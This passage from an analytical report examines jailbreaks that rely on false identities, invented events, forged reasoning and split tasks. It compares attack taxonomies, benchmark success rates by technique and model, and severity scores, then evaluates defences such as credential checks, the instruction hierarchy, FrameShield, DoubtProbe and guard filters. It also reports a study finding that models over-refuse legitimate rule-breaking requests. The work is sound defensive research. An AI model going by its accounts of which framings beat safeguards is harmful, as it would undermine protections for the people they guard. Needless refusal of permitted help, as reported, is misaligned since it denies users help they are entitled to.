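| Forged reasoning | Unclear | No example | No entry; prefix injection is closest | Fabricated dialogue |
| Split task | Out of scope | No example; follow-ups are closest | Decomposition or incremental poisoning | No entry for the series; each turn gets its own label |

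Giarrusso and colleagues divide false-identity attacks among three families. They classify an appeal to authority as persuasion, a claim that the model is running in administrator mode as privilege escalation, and a claim to be doing research as benign context framing, which belongs to the impersonation family. An intruder who poses as a hired tester could fit any of these labels, or several at once.

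The three families succeeded in 14.4%, 11.0% and 15.1% of the conversations that used them, compared with 6.4% when students simply asked. These figures can't be combined into a single success rate for false identity, because each family also includes many attacks that don't involve it. The rates also come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and some of the tasks were harmless, such as getting it to reveal a hidden word.

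PIAtlas has a clearer rule. It classifies a role the user claims as social engineering and a role the user gives the model as scenario framing. Anthropic's two accounts of the GTG-1002 campaign both include the claim that the work was defensive testing, but they differ on whether the hackers or Claude played the security firm's employee, so the rule would put them in different classes.

The reconstruction requests that Hajizadeh studied are suited to a system that allows several labels per attack. In PIAtlas, the invented event counts as a false premise and the forensic analyst as a persona. The attack worked well only when it used both. MLCommons allows only one leaf per attack, so an annotator would have to choose which of the two is dominant.

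A false history can also take several forms, which Giarrusso and colleagues classify separately. They count text that the model mistakes for earlier conversation as a conflicting-goals attack, a long series of invented exchanges as data poisoning, and telling the model that it has granted the request before as persuasion. In the shop example, editing the stored conversation and merely saying "you already approved my refund" would therefore belong to different families, although both make the same false claim.

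In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis file forged reasoning under fabricated dialogue, a kind of structural spoofing, but this rule doesn't fully match their test for structural spoofing. The test is whether the text contains structure that imitates the conversation's trusted format, such as a fake role tag. The forgeries of Ye and colleagues worked through style and needed no tag. An annotator who applied the test strictly might file them as arguments for complying, even though the experiment with absurd reasons is evidence against that explanation of how they work.

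Labels that describe one message at a time work worst for split tasks. PIAtlas leaves out the order of turns, which it treats as a matter of delivery, so it would label each harmless question in a series as a plain command. The two entries of Giarrusso and colleagues cover fragments that the model later puts together and turns that grow steadily more harmful, but neither covers someone who asks four harmless questions in four separate conversations.

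None of the catalogues has a category that really fits "Fix this code". The closest is the Italian study's "no technique" label, which the researchers added for students who asked directly.

PIAtlas's annotators deliberately label the text without guessing at the sender's intent, so a claim gets the same label whether it is true or false. This makes the labels consistent. On 300 records, the automated labels matched the first author's with a score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 is perfect. Ignoring whether a claim is true does little harm for indirect injection, because an outsider has no right to instruct the model even if what he says about himself is true. But a user's claim that a program's owner has hired him is either an attack or useful information, depending on whether it is true.

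This problem matters in practice when someone uses a catalogue to detect attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks. It identified 65.9% of them as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. Since all 91 were attacks, the test could not show how often the taxonomy would lead GPT-5 to flag honest users. The researchers consider such false alarms less severe than missed attacks, but that view is harder to accept when real nurses and testers make the same claims as attackers.

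### The MLCommons results

In October 2026 MLCommons published results for eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Maple and colleagues sent every model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, both unaltered and with known jailbreaks applied. For most types of harm, an answer counted as unsafe if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable or gave usable help.

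The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues call the Resilience Gap. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The results do not show whether those three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or answered in a form that the automated judges misread.

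The attacks greatly increased the rate of unsafe answers to requests that the models nearly always refused in plain form. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, although the first figure is only three of 192 answers. Role-play and templates succeeded most often (35.7%), followed by wrappers and schemas (32.8%), which put the request inside a structured format. Encoding, direct commands to override the rules, and small changes to the text succeeded only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

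The automated judges make these percentages uncertain. On answers labelled by people, they marked 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still score 37.9%, about twice the rate that Maple and colleagues measured under attack. The judges must therefore have wrongly marked a much smaller share of safe answers as unsafe in the benchmark, so readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise.

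For condition-based jailbreaks, the benchmark's omissions matter more than its averages. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but left out the results for the one in the Content Framing and Deception category, citing an unexplained limitation in the automated judges. Judging by its name, that category covers false identities and invented events, so the 18.65% figure probably includes few or none of them.

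The benchmark also covers only single messages, so it excludes attacks that split a task across several messages. Its attackers control only the prompt, so they cannot forge a conversation history through an API. A forged exchange inside a single message would be within its scope, but MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it used.

Restoring the missing category would only partly fill the gap. Two reviewers picked the requests, preferring those with a clearly hazardous aim, and a model should refuse most such requests whoever sends them. Adding a false claim to one of them, like the supposed virologist's in the first section, would show whether the claim weakens a refusal, but not how well a model handles a dual-use request whose right answer depends on the claim.

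### Universal jailbreaks in two of four models

In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested whether combinations of their 67 building blocks could serve as universal jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

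| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The team estimates that an attacker with its tools would spend about $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, it estimates a cost of more than $14,200 in any one field, if a universal jailbreak exists at all. The success counts are probably too low, because in a validation sample the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

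A zero in the table does not mean that a model is secure, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

The study is well designed to show what a single technique contributes, because the building blocks vary independently in the random combinations. For each block, including false authority and fabricated turns, the researchers subtracted the success rate of combinations without it from the rate of those with it. But the published results identify the blocks only by number, as in "Primitive 9". The expert relied heavily on five blocks that raised the success rate and left out five that made no difference or lowered it, and outsiders can't tell whether either group included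 false authority or fabricated turns.

The choice of requests limits the findings in much the same way as in the MLCommons benchmark. For half of their requests, Timm and colleagues asked specialists to look for any that someone could make sound benign without changing the substance, and revised the ones they found. Their example is a question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun without the stated purpose. The other half state a harmful aim openly. These choices simplify scoring, because any full answer is a failure, but they exclude requests for which the asker's identity or purpose should change the answer.

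### What the testers withhold

Both organisations hold back details to avoid helping attackers, and MLCommons also wants to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They withhold the attack prompts, the code and the identity of each attack, but keep the evidence available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They gave the developers of the tested models 14 days' notice.

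MLCommons also withholds each model's results by type of harm because it cannot yet properly calculate their margins of error. A member organisation proposed publishing such sensitive results only with those margins. Child-safety experts said that model-by-model results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations working against it, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future releases.

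Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before publication and offer it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

FAR.AI's results provide a good argument for hiding the success rate of false authority, even though anyone could think of lying about a job. Of the randomly chosen combinations of building blocks, 6.3% produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those chosen by a tester who knew which blocks tend to work. A ranked list of named techniques would give attackers some of that knowledge. But hiding the rate also means the public still has no figure from either of these large tests for the most ordinary condition-based jailbreak.

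### Scales of severity

The dispute over Fable 5 showed what can happen without an agreed measure of severity, when a contested jailbreak led to an export directive that CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes as unprecedented. Anthropic then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below it. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

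- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. As SecurityBrief UK describes it, the axis separates public techniques from those that take ordinary testing to find and those that take specialist work.

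The sum of the four scores gives the level. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise, the rater may use judgement to raise the level but not to lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

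In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is open for comment until 21 December.

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, has a score with a published formula. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* compares its purpose to that of CVSS, the standard score that helps security teams decide which software flaws to repair first. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the calculation as

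score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*),

where *V* is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models, *R* is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. If the tactic does not carry over to other subjects at all, *R* is zero.

Suppose a user falsely claims to be a hired security tester. The claim works on models from two of five vendors and on four of ten models, and the answers average 90% for fidelity. The claim doesn't help with questions about drugs or weapons, so *R* is zero. But a rater could also define the tactic more broadly, as lying about one's profession. The user could then pose as a pharmacist or a chemist, and *R* could be as high as 1.

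| Term | Weight | Claim to be a hired tester | Any false profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors (*V*) | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Models (*M*) | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Subjects (*R*) | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Fidelity (*F*) | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score out of 10 | | 4.3 | 7.3 |

The user's sentence and the answer are the same in both columns, so the three-point difference comes entirely from how the rater names the tactic. Encodings have this problem too, but their wording sets a natural boundary. A false condition can be described in many ways, from "claims to be a tester" to "lies about the facts".

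### Scoring a false condition

A real tester who sends the same message gets the same answer, and the formula would give it the same score. Anthropic's scale has the same limitation. None of its four axes records who is asking or what authorisation they have, although Anthropic uses those facts to decide what high-risk security work to allow.

This is partly appropriate. In the first section's inequality, capability gain is an estimate of *h*, the harm from answering a dishonest sender, so it need not account for *q*, the share of honest senders. A company deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak needs to know how much harm the jailbreak could do. An answer that helps no attacker is not urgent, even if someone lied to get it.

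A false claim about one's job should score high on two of Anthropic's axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, because lying about a job takes no skill with language models and is familiar to everyone. But if the model only does what other tools can do, the capability gain is zero and the rater never reaches those axes.

Split tasks are harder to score because Anthropic defines capability gain by what a single successful jailbreak provides. If a rater looks at only one answer about ticket printing, the gain is zero and the scoring ends, even though the gain from the combined answers may be substantial. The closest rule in the draft lets a rater raise the level when several open findings are worse in combination, but it applies to separate jailbreaks, not the parts of one.

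The draft also lets a rater raise the level when a jailbreak has no near-term remedy because it exploits a fundamental capability. This reason suits false conditions better. A plausible false story from a stranger arguably exploits such a capability, since accepting true stories is part of being useful. Raising the level would record that the problem is hard to fix, but the rater decides whether to raise it.

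Neither score includes the harm a fix would do to honest users. Fixing an ordinary software flaw often does them little harm, because few people depend on the flaw. But real testers depend on a model accepting their claim to have permission. A company could lower the hypothetical claim's score from 4.3 to zero by refusing everyone who makes it, and this would count as a complete success under the formula even though real testers would be refused too.

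## Defences that check the conditions as well as the wording

A defence can treat real testers and impostors differently only if it has information that distinguishes them, and the request may not provide it. As the first section explained, a rule based only on the text has to treat an honest sender and a liar the same way if they send the same words.

Most attackers do not imitate honest users perfectly, so text filters still catch some of them. Let *M* be the share of malicious requests that a filter blocks and *H* the share of honest ones. For any filter that reads only text,

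*M* − *H* ≤ *D*, where *D* = ½ Σ |*p*ₘ(*x*) − *p*ₕ(*x*)|.

The sum runs over all possible texts *x*, and *p*ₘ(*x*) and *p*ₕ(*x*) are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest sender write *x*. *D* is 0 if the two groups write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never send the same text. A filter gains only from texts that malicious senders use more often than honest ones, and *D* adds up those differences in probability.

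Suppose a fifth of attackers reveal their intent, as the supposed bounty hunter did by asking to delete the logs, and the rest write just like honest users. *D* is then 0.2. A filter can catch that fifth without blocking any honest users. To catch 60% of attackers, even the best possible filter has to block half of the honest users, and to catch 90%, it has to block 87.5% of them.

### What a check on the sender adds

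Suppose a model receives 100,000 identical requests, of which 100 are malicious. Blocking them all stops the 100 attackers but also wrongly refuses 99,900 other people.

The company could instead check senders outside the conversation, for instance by looking up a professional licence. If 95% of 99,900 honest senders and 2% of 100 malicious ones pass, the model serves 94,905 honest people and 2 attackers. It still turns away 4,995 honest people, who may have lost a document or work in a trade that doesn't issue licences.

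Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much harm answering an attacker does compared with the benefit of answering an honest person. The table shows the total benefit minus the total harm, counting the benefit of answering one honest person as 1 and leaving out the resources the check uses.

| Harm of one malicious answer | Answer everyone | Answer those who pass | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
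| 10 | 98,900 | 94,885 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −100 | 92,905 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −9,900,100 | −105,095 | 0 |

Answering everyone is best if the harm is below about 51 times the benefit, because honest people would then lose more from the check than it would prevent in harm. Refusing everyone is best if the harm is above about 47,000 times the benefit. Between these values, the check is best. Without it, the company would have to start refusing everyone when the harm reached 999 times the benefit.

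### Stolen and bought credentials

The 2% pass rate will rise if attackers can get verified accounts. Suppose 10 of the 100 malicious senders steal or buy an account that always passes, while the other 90 still pass 2% of the time. About 12 attackers then get an answer instead of 2, and refusing everyone becomes the best policy once the harm exceeds about 8,000 times the benefit.

If malicious senders pass the check as often as honest ones, 95 of them get through. The company turns away 4,995 honest people and 5 attackers. Among those who pass, honest senders still outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, as they did before the check, so passing is no evidence that a sender is honest.

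The attackers who pass are also unlikely to be typical. They may include those able to do the most damage, since a well-funded group could register a real security company and apply under its name. One stolen account can also send many requests.

The company can close a verified account if it is misused. Verification also makes it easier to connect requests made over time, which helps the monitors that look for split tasks. The company can ask for fresh proof before the riskiest requests, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. But this adds delay for honest users, and it does not stop an account holder who is cooperating with the attacker.

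### What a credential can prove

Anthropic makes verified access a condition for allowing the high-risk work that Fable 5 now blocks. That work includes the break-in tests and exploit development mentioned earlier, as well as bug bounties and security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems. Anthropic's partner access to Mythos 5 and its verification of some defenders are narrower versions of this arrangement.

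A programme of this kind can ask for several sorts of evidence, and each leaves something unproved:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Who opened the account | Who is using it now, their job and their purpose |
| Professional licence or employer's confirmation | The account holder's occupation | Whether this request is part of the job |
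| Proof of control over a website or code repository | The sender's right to change that system | Plans to attack other people who run the same code |
| Contract with the owner of a system | Permission to test named systems for a set period | Whether each request stays within the contract |

A student, an unpaid maintainer of open-source software or a self-employed tester between contracts may have none of the last three in a form that a programme accepts, whereas large companies can easily supply them all. A strict programme may exclude many of the people who repair widely used software, while a lenient one is easier to deceive.

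A contract is the most useful evidence because it relates to the request as well as the person. But someone has to compare the contract with the work. An agent can do part of this comparison automatically if the company gives it a list of permitted targets and the surrounding software blocks connections to anything else.

Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block all prohibited uses, even for verified users, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as getting past antivirus software.

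### Ranking the sources of instructions

Some claims do not need checking, because the right response is the same whether they are true or false. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions in a conversation. Developers' instructions in the system prompt outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a web page or other tool result. The training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict, and teaches it to follow both when they do not.

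Suppose a pharmacy's system prompt forbids its chat assistant from discussing doses of prescription medicines, and a user writes that he owns the pharmacy and is lifting the rule. Under the instruction hierarchy, his message has only a user's authority, whoever he claims to be. A real owner could change the system prompt, so the assistant can keep to the rule without deciding whether the user is lying. Similarly, text on a web page doesn't gain the user's authority by claiming to speak for the user.

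Another user tells a general assistant, which has no such rule, that he is looking after his father, and asks how much of a medicine is dangerous. He may be lying about the reason, but he has not claimed any power to change the rules, and users are entitled to ask questions. Because his message conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, the hierarchy doesn't help the assistant decide whether to believe him.

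Some claims of identity cause the same difficulty. If a company's system prompt instructs the assistant to quote wholesale prices to staff, a user who says he works there is invoking the company's own rule. The assistant should follow that rule under the hierarchy, but it still can't tell whether he is staff. The company can solve this by making staff log in and recording the result in the system prompt.

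The ranking also works only if the model correctly identifies the source of each text. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, text from a tool often passed for the user's if it imitated the layout of a user's message. A provider that enforces the ranking in software, by withholding a tool unless an authorised person has approved its use, does not rely on the model to identify sources correctly.

### Separating the goal from the framing

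Another approach is to judge the requested task regardless of the story around it. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt as a goal *G* combined with a framing *F*. The goal is the task the user wants done, and the framing is how they present it, for example as a scene in a film script.

They suppose that a model weighs the rewards *r* of doing the task against its penalties *c*, and complies if

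*ω*(*F*) · (*r* − *c*) > *U*,

where *U* is a threshold that the model learned in training and *ω*(*F*) is a set of weights that depends on the framing. A jailbreak of this kind leaves *r* and *c* as they were and changes only the weights, so that the model takes the penalties less seriously.

This is a good description of a film script about cheating in an exam, but it fits less well when the right answer to a request depends on the story. For example, if a program's owner really has hired the sender to test it, the expected harm of the answer is smaller. The claim then changes *c*, and the model would be wrong to ignore it.

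To separate a prompt's goal from its framing, Farzam and colleagues needed prompts that shared one but not the other. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing jailbreaks and harmless prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other. With the plain requests added, this gave 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to convert a language model's internal state into two shorter lists of numbers. The training made the first lists more similar for prompts with the same goal, and the second lists more similar for prompts with the same framing. It also penalised overlap between the two lists and required that the original state could be rebuilt from both together.

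The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. The researchers recorded the framing of about 1,200 harmless prompts and measured how far each new prompt departed from that pattern. FrameShield flags any prompt that departs further than 95% of the harmless ones did, so by design it should flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

Farzam and colleagues tested two versions of the detector on eight open models. The version that reads the model's final layer was correct on 58% to 82% of prompts, depending on the model. The version that first searches for the most informative layer scored 74% to 94%, although for two models the layer it used was worse than the final one. JBShield, an earlier detector that the researchers considered the best of its kind, scored 59% to 75%.

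The separation between framing and goal was incomplete. On Llama-3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal explained 18%. FrameShield may therefore be detecting harmful goals as well as suspicious framings. This could make it more accurate on these prompts, but it weakens the claim that it will work equally well on new harmful goals.

A second comparison, on the jailbreaks the researchers started from, is harder to interpret. FrameShield's final-layer version scored 92% on Mistral 7B, while Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, scored 74%. The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that were correct. Llama Guard's two scores are consistent with a test made up only of jailbreaks, but FrameShield's are not, so the two detectors may have faced different mixtures of prompts.

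A false alarm rate of 5% is also high for a public service. If 1 request in 1,000 were malicious and FrameShield caught every one, only about 1 flag in 51 would be correct, much as with Magnet's alarms.

An unusual framing also doesn't show that a claim is false. A real nurse describing a strange emergency may deviate more from the normal pattern than an impostor with an ordinary story. FrameShield reads the model's internal state, which contains no information about the sender beyond what the text supplied, so the limit set by *D* applies to it too.

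### Rebuilding the request

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for deception in what a summary of the request leaves out. One language model breaks the request into labelled blocks, and another rewrites the request from the blocks alone. A third compares the rewritten version with the original. If something important is missing, the system treats the loss as a sign that the sender hid part of the task. A separate check examines the original for harmful meaning, and the system blocks the request if either check flags it.

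The reconstruction tests whether the content of a request survives but doesn't check whether anything supports it. A plain sentence such as "the owner hired me to test this" should survive whether or not it is true.

The results fit this limit. Yin and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-72B and also used it to run the checks. The table gives attack success rates for three of the nine attack sets, the average over all nine, and the share of harmless requests refused. CodeAttack hides a request inside programming structures, PAIR has one model reword a request until another complies, and DAN prompts tell the model to play a character without rules.

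| Defence | CodeAttack | PAIR | DAN role-play | Average, nine sets | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 45.1% | 42.8% | 23.7% | 0.1% |
| Reconstruction only | 0.4% | 34.2% | 42.3% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Reading for harm only | 8.7% | 4.9% | 32.6% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| Both | 0.1% | 4.9% | 24.9% | 3.3% | 1.9% |

Reconstruction nearly eliminated the attacks that broke a request into parts but did almost nothing against fluent role-play. Role-play makes up about five-sixths of the attacks that still get through the full system.

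The full system's 24.9% attack success rate on role-play may be optimistic. Reconstruction alone lowered the rate by only half a percentage point, yet adding it to the other check seems to have lowered it by nearly eight more points. If each check had blocked the same prompts in every run, the combined rate could not have fallen below about 32%. Either the verdicts varied between runs, or the versions must have differed in some other way.

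DoubtProbe refused far fewer harmless requests than some defences with similar or better records against attacks. Llama Guard 2 held the average attack success rate to 2.6% but caused 59.1% of harmless requests to be refused. SmoothLLM, which scrambles several copies of each prompt and compares the answers, cut the rate to 0.4% but refused 96.4% of harmless requests. DoubtProbe runs while the model writes its answer, so it added only 5% to the response time, though Yin and colleagues timed it on just ten prompts.

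Attackers who adapt to the defence succeed more often than these averages. When Yin and colleagues let three automated attacks keep revising their prompts, the attacks succeeded on 4%, 10% and 22% of 100 harmful goals. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced Qwen, the average success rate on the fixed prompts was still only 4.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 4.6%.

### Filters that react to the story

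Companies that build on someone else's model often add their own filter. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 such systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells these systems. Some are dedicated detectors, which are usually small and fast. Others are general models, such as GPT-5.4, instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful.

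The best filters do very well on plainly worded requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a dedicated safety classifier, flagged 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests and none of 300 harmless ones.

Waibl and colleagues then put harmful and harmless requests into the same kinds of jailbreak wrapper. One group of wrappers is the closest to false conditions because it combines role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and two related techniques. It contains 620 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The last column of the table, *M* − *H*, is the share of harmful prompts caught minus the share of harmless ones flagged.

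| System | Type | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 99.2% | 94.0% | 5 |
| PIGuard | Dedicated | 91.3% | 94.0% | −3 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | Dedicated | 70.5% | 70.0% | 1 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Dedicated | 68.9% | 62.0% | 7 |
| LLM Guard | Dedicated | 51.9% | 63.0% | −11 |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 92.4% | 7.0% | 85 |
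| GPT-5.4 | General | 92.4% | 12.0% | 80 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.0% | 19.0% | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 85.3% | 20.0% | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 67.4% | 9.6% | 58 |

A system that flagged prompts at random would flag harmful and harmless ones at about the same rate, and none of the dedicated detectors did much better. They seem to have reacted to the wrapper and largely ignored the request inside it. Lakera Guard's 99.2% detection rate would look excellent in a test without harmless prompts. The false alarm rates are uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way, because each system saw only 100 harmless prompts, once each, but this does not change the pattern.

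Not every general model did well. Ministral 3B, the smallest general model the researchers tested from the French company Mistral, caught 92.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Newer or larger models in a family did not reliably catch more jailbreaks across the whole benchmark, but they usually raised fewer false alarms.

PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections and raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless texts, but it could not distinguish harmful from harmless requests inside a story. A prompt injection is often visible in the text because a document should not give orders. Claiming to be a doctor is not wrong in itself, so a detector that learns to recognise such claims will flag real doctors.

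Greater accuracy takes more time and money. On average over the jailbreak and injection tests, GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost about $1.05 per 1,000 prompts, while Lakera Guard took 0.21 seconds per prompt. GPT-5 mini was better value than GPT-5.2, at about $0.11 per 1,000 prompts, but it was much worse at catching encoded requests.

The general models succeeded by judging the request and discounting the story, as Farzam and colleagues recommend. This was the right approach because Waibl and colleagues chose only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. A request to find the flaws in a program belongs in neither group. Without the story, the request is the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an intruder, so even GPT-5 mini would have no way to tell the two cases apart.

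### The cost of distrust

Making a model more suspicious usually makes it refuse more honest people. Cui and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety scores and over-refusal rates across 32 models, a result cited in *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026). Tests of over-refusal normally use requests that only sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting. Pattison and colleagues instead tested how models respond when a user actually wants to break a rule but has a good reason.

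They divided such reasons into four families:

- The authority behind the rule is illegitimate, for instance because it has no jurisdiction.
- The rule itself is unjust or absurd.
- The rule is reasonable, but someone is applying it unfairly, for example retroactively.
- The rule is valid, but the user has a compelling reason for an exception.

A control group contained fair rules that deserve obedience. The researchers combined these with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help. Automated checks removed cases where a moderate, impartial person might defend the rule. 18 model configurations from seven families answered the requests, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers.

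When there was a good reason to break the rule, the models gave no usable help 75.4% of the time. This includes outright refusals and answers that offered only sympathy, general information or a suggestion to complain through official channels. In the control cases the models helped 4.2% of the time, so they distinguished somewhat between fair and unfair rules.

The risk of sharing dangerous information explains only part of the models' reluctance to help. An automated check classified 57.4% of the cases as needing information that could be harmful in itself, such as how to get around a security system. In the other cases, the models gave no usable help 59.6% of the time.

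| Model | Helped when the rule deserved to be broken |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 58.0% |
| All configurations | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 family, five configurations | 7.7–10.8% |

Grok 4 also helped with 33.5% of requests to evade fair rules, so its higher rate does not show better judgement. Extra reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 more helpful, as it helped in 9.7% of cases with reasoning and 9.9% without.

In cases where there was a good reason to break the rule, the models discussed whether it deserved to be followed 57.5% of the time, but often refused to help anyway. That figure is probably too high, because GPT-5.4 tended to identify such discussion where human reviewers found none. The reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether an answer had helped.

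Pattison and colleagues treat the refusals as failures of moral reasoning, which is persuasive if the user's story is true, as the study assumes. But a tenant who is breaking a fair rule can call it unfair, and the model has only his account to go on, as with the supposed tester. Some caution is therefore reasonable when the help could hurt someone else.

Caution is harder to justify in the cases that involve no dangerous knowledge. If a dishonest tenant gets advice on evading a sensible noise rule, the harm is usually small, so by the inequality in the first section, the model should help even if a fair number of users are lying. But some of the unhelpful answers that the study counts against the model may be right, for instance when a complaint would work better than evasion. The 75.4% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of unjustified refusal, though even half that rate would be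 high.

### Judging by the likely range of askers

A model that cannot tell senders apart can still estimate who is likely to send a given text and choose the answer that would do the most good across that group. The table of policies at the start uses this approach for the 100,000 requests. The approach does not depend on any particular sender being truthful, and a false claim does no special damage because the estimate already allows for liars.

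Anthropic applies the same reasoning to finding software flaws. Public reports of flaws reach both attackers and defenders, but the company notes that the security community has long considered responsible publication worthwhile because defenders gain more from it than attackers do. For the same reason, Anthropic intends to let anyone use Fable 5 to take apart and study malicious software or ask about past vulnerabilities.

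However, the developer has to estimate the mix of honest and malicious users, and that mix changes with what the model answers. If one model answers a question that all its competitors refuse, malicious users will move to it. Suppose the 100 malicious requests in the example become 1,000 while the honest ones stay at 99,900. Answering everyone then stops being worthwhile when the harm from a malicious request reaches about 100 times the benefit from an honest one, instead of 999 times. An estimate based on last year's users may therefore be badly wrong this year.

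People also disagree about how much harm a request could do, and nobody has good data on the rarest and worst outcomes. An error by a factor of ten can reverse the decision on a request near the threshold, though it hardly matters for a question about medicine doses that any reference book answers.

### Refusing whatever the context

A fixed refusal avoids these estimates. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, because no story, forged permission or stolen account changes the answer. This is valuable where the possible harm is extreme, since an attacker can try to persuade a model that considers exceptions to make one.

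Anthropic applies this reasoning in its prohibited category. It argues that answering requests in this category helps attackers far more than it helps defenders, without claiming that the requests are always malicious.

The harm to users depends on how long the list is. A short list of extreme requests affects few honest people, and many of them can use specialist tools instead. If a developer adds every request that might be misused, the result is closer to the behaviour Pattison and colleagues measured, where models turned away people with harmless problems because the request mentioned breaking a rule. In practice, the safety margin around Fable 5's classifiers lengthens the list.

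The two approaches are compatible, because considering the full range of askers also leads to a fixed refusal when the harm is large enough. In the example, even a check that stops 98 of every 100 attackers is not good enough once the harm from answering one attacker exceeds about 47,000 times the benefit of answering one honest asker. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people may well exceed that ratio. Most questions from nurses, tenants and programmers are far below it, and many are low enough that the model can answer without any check.
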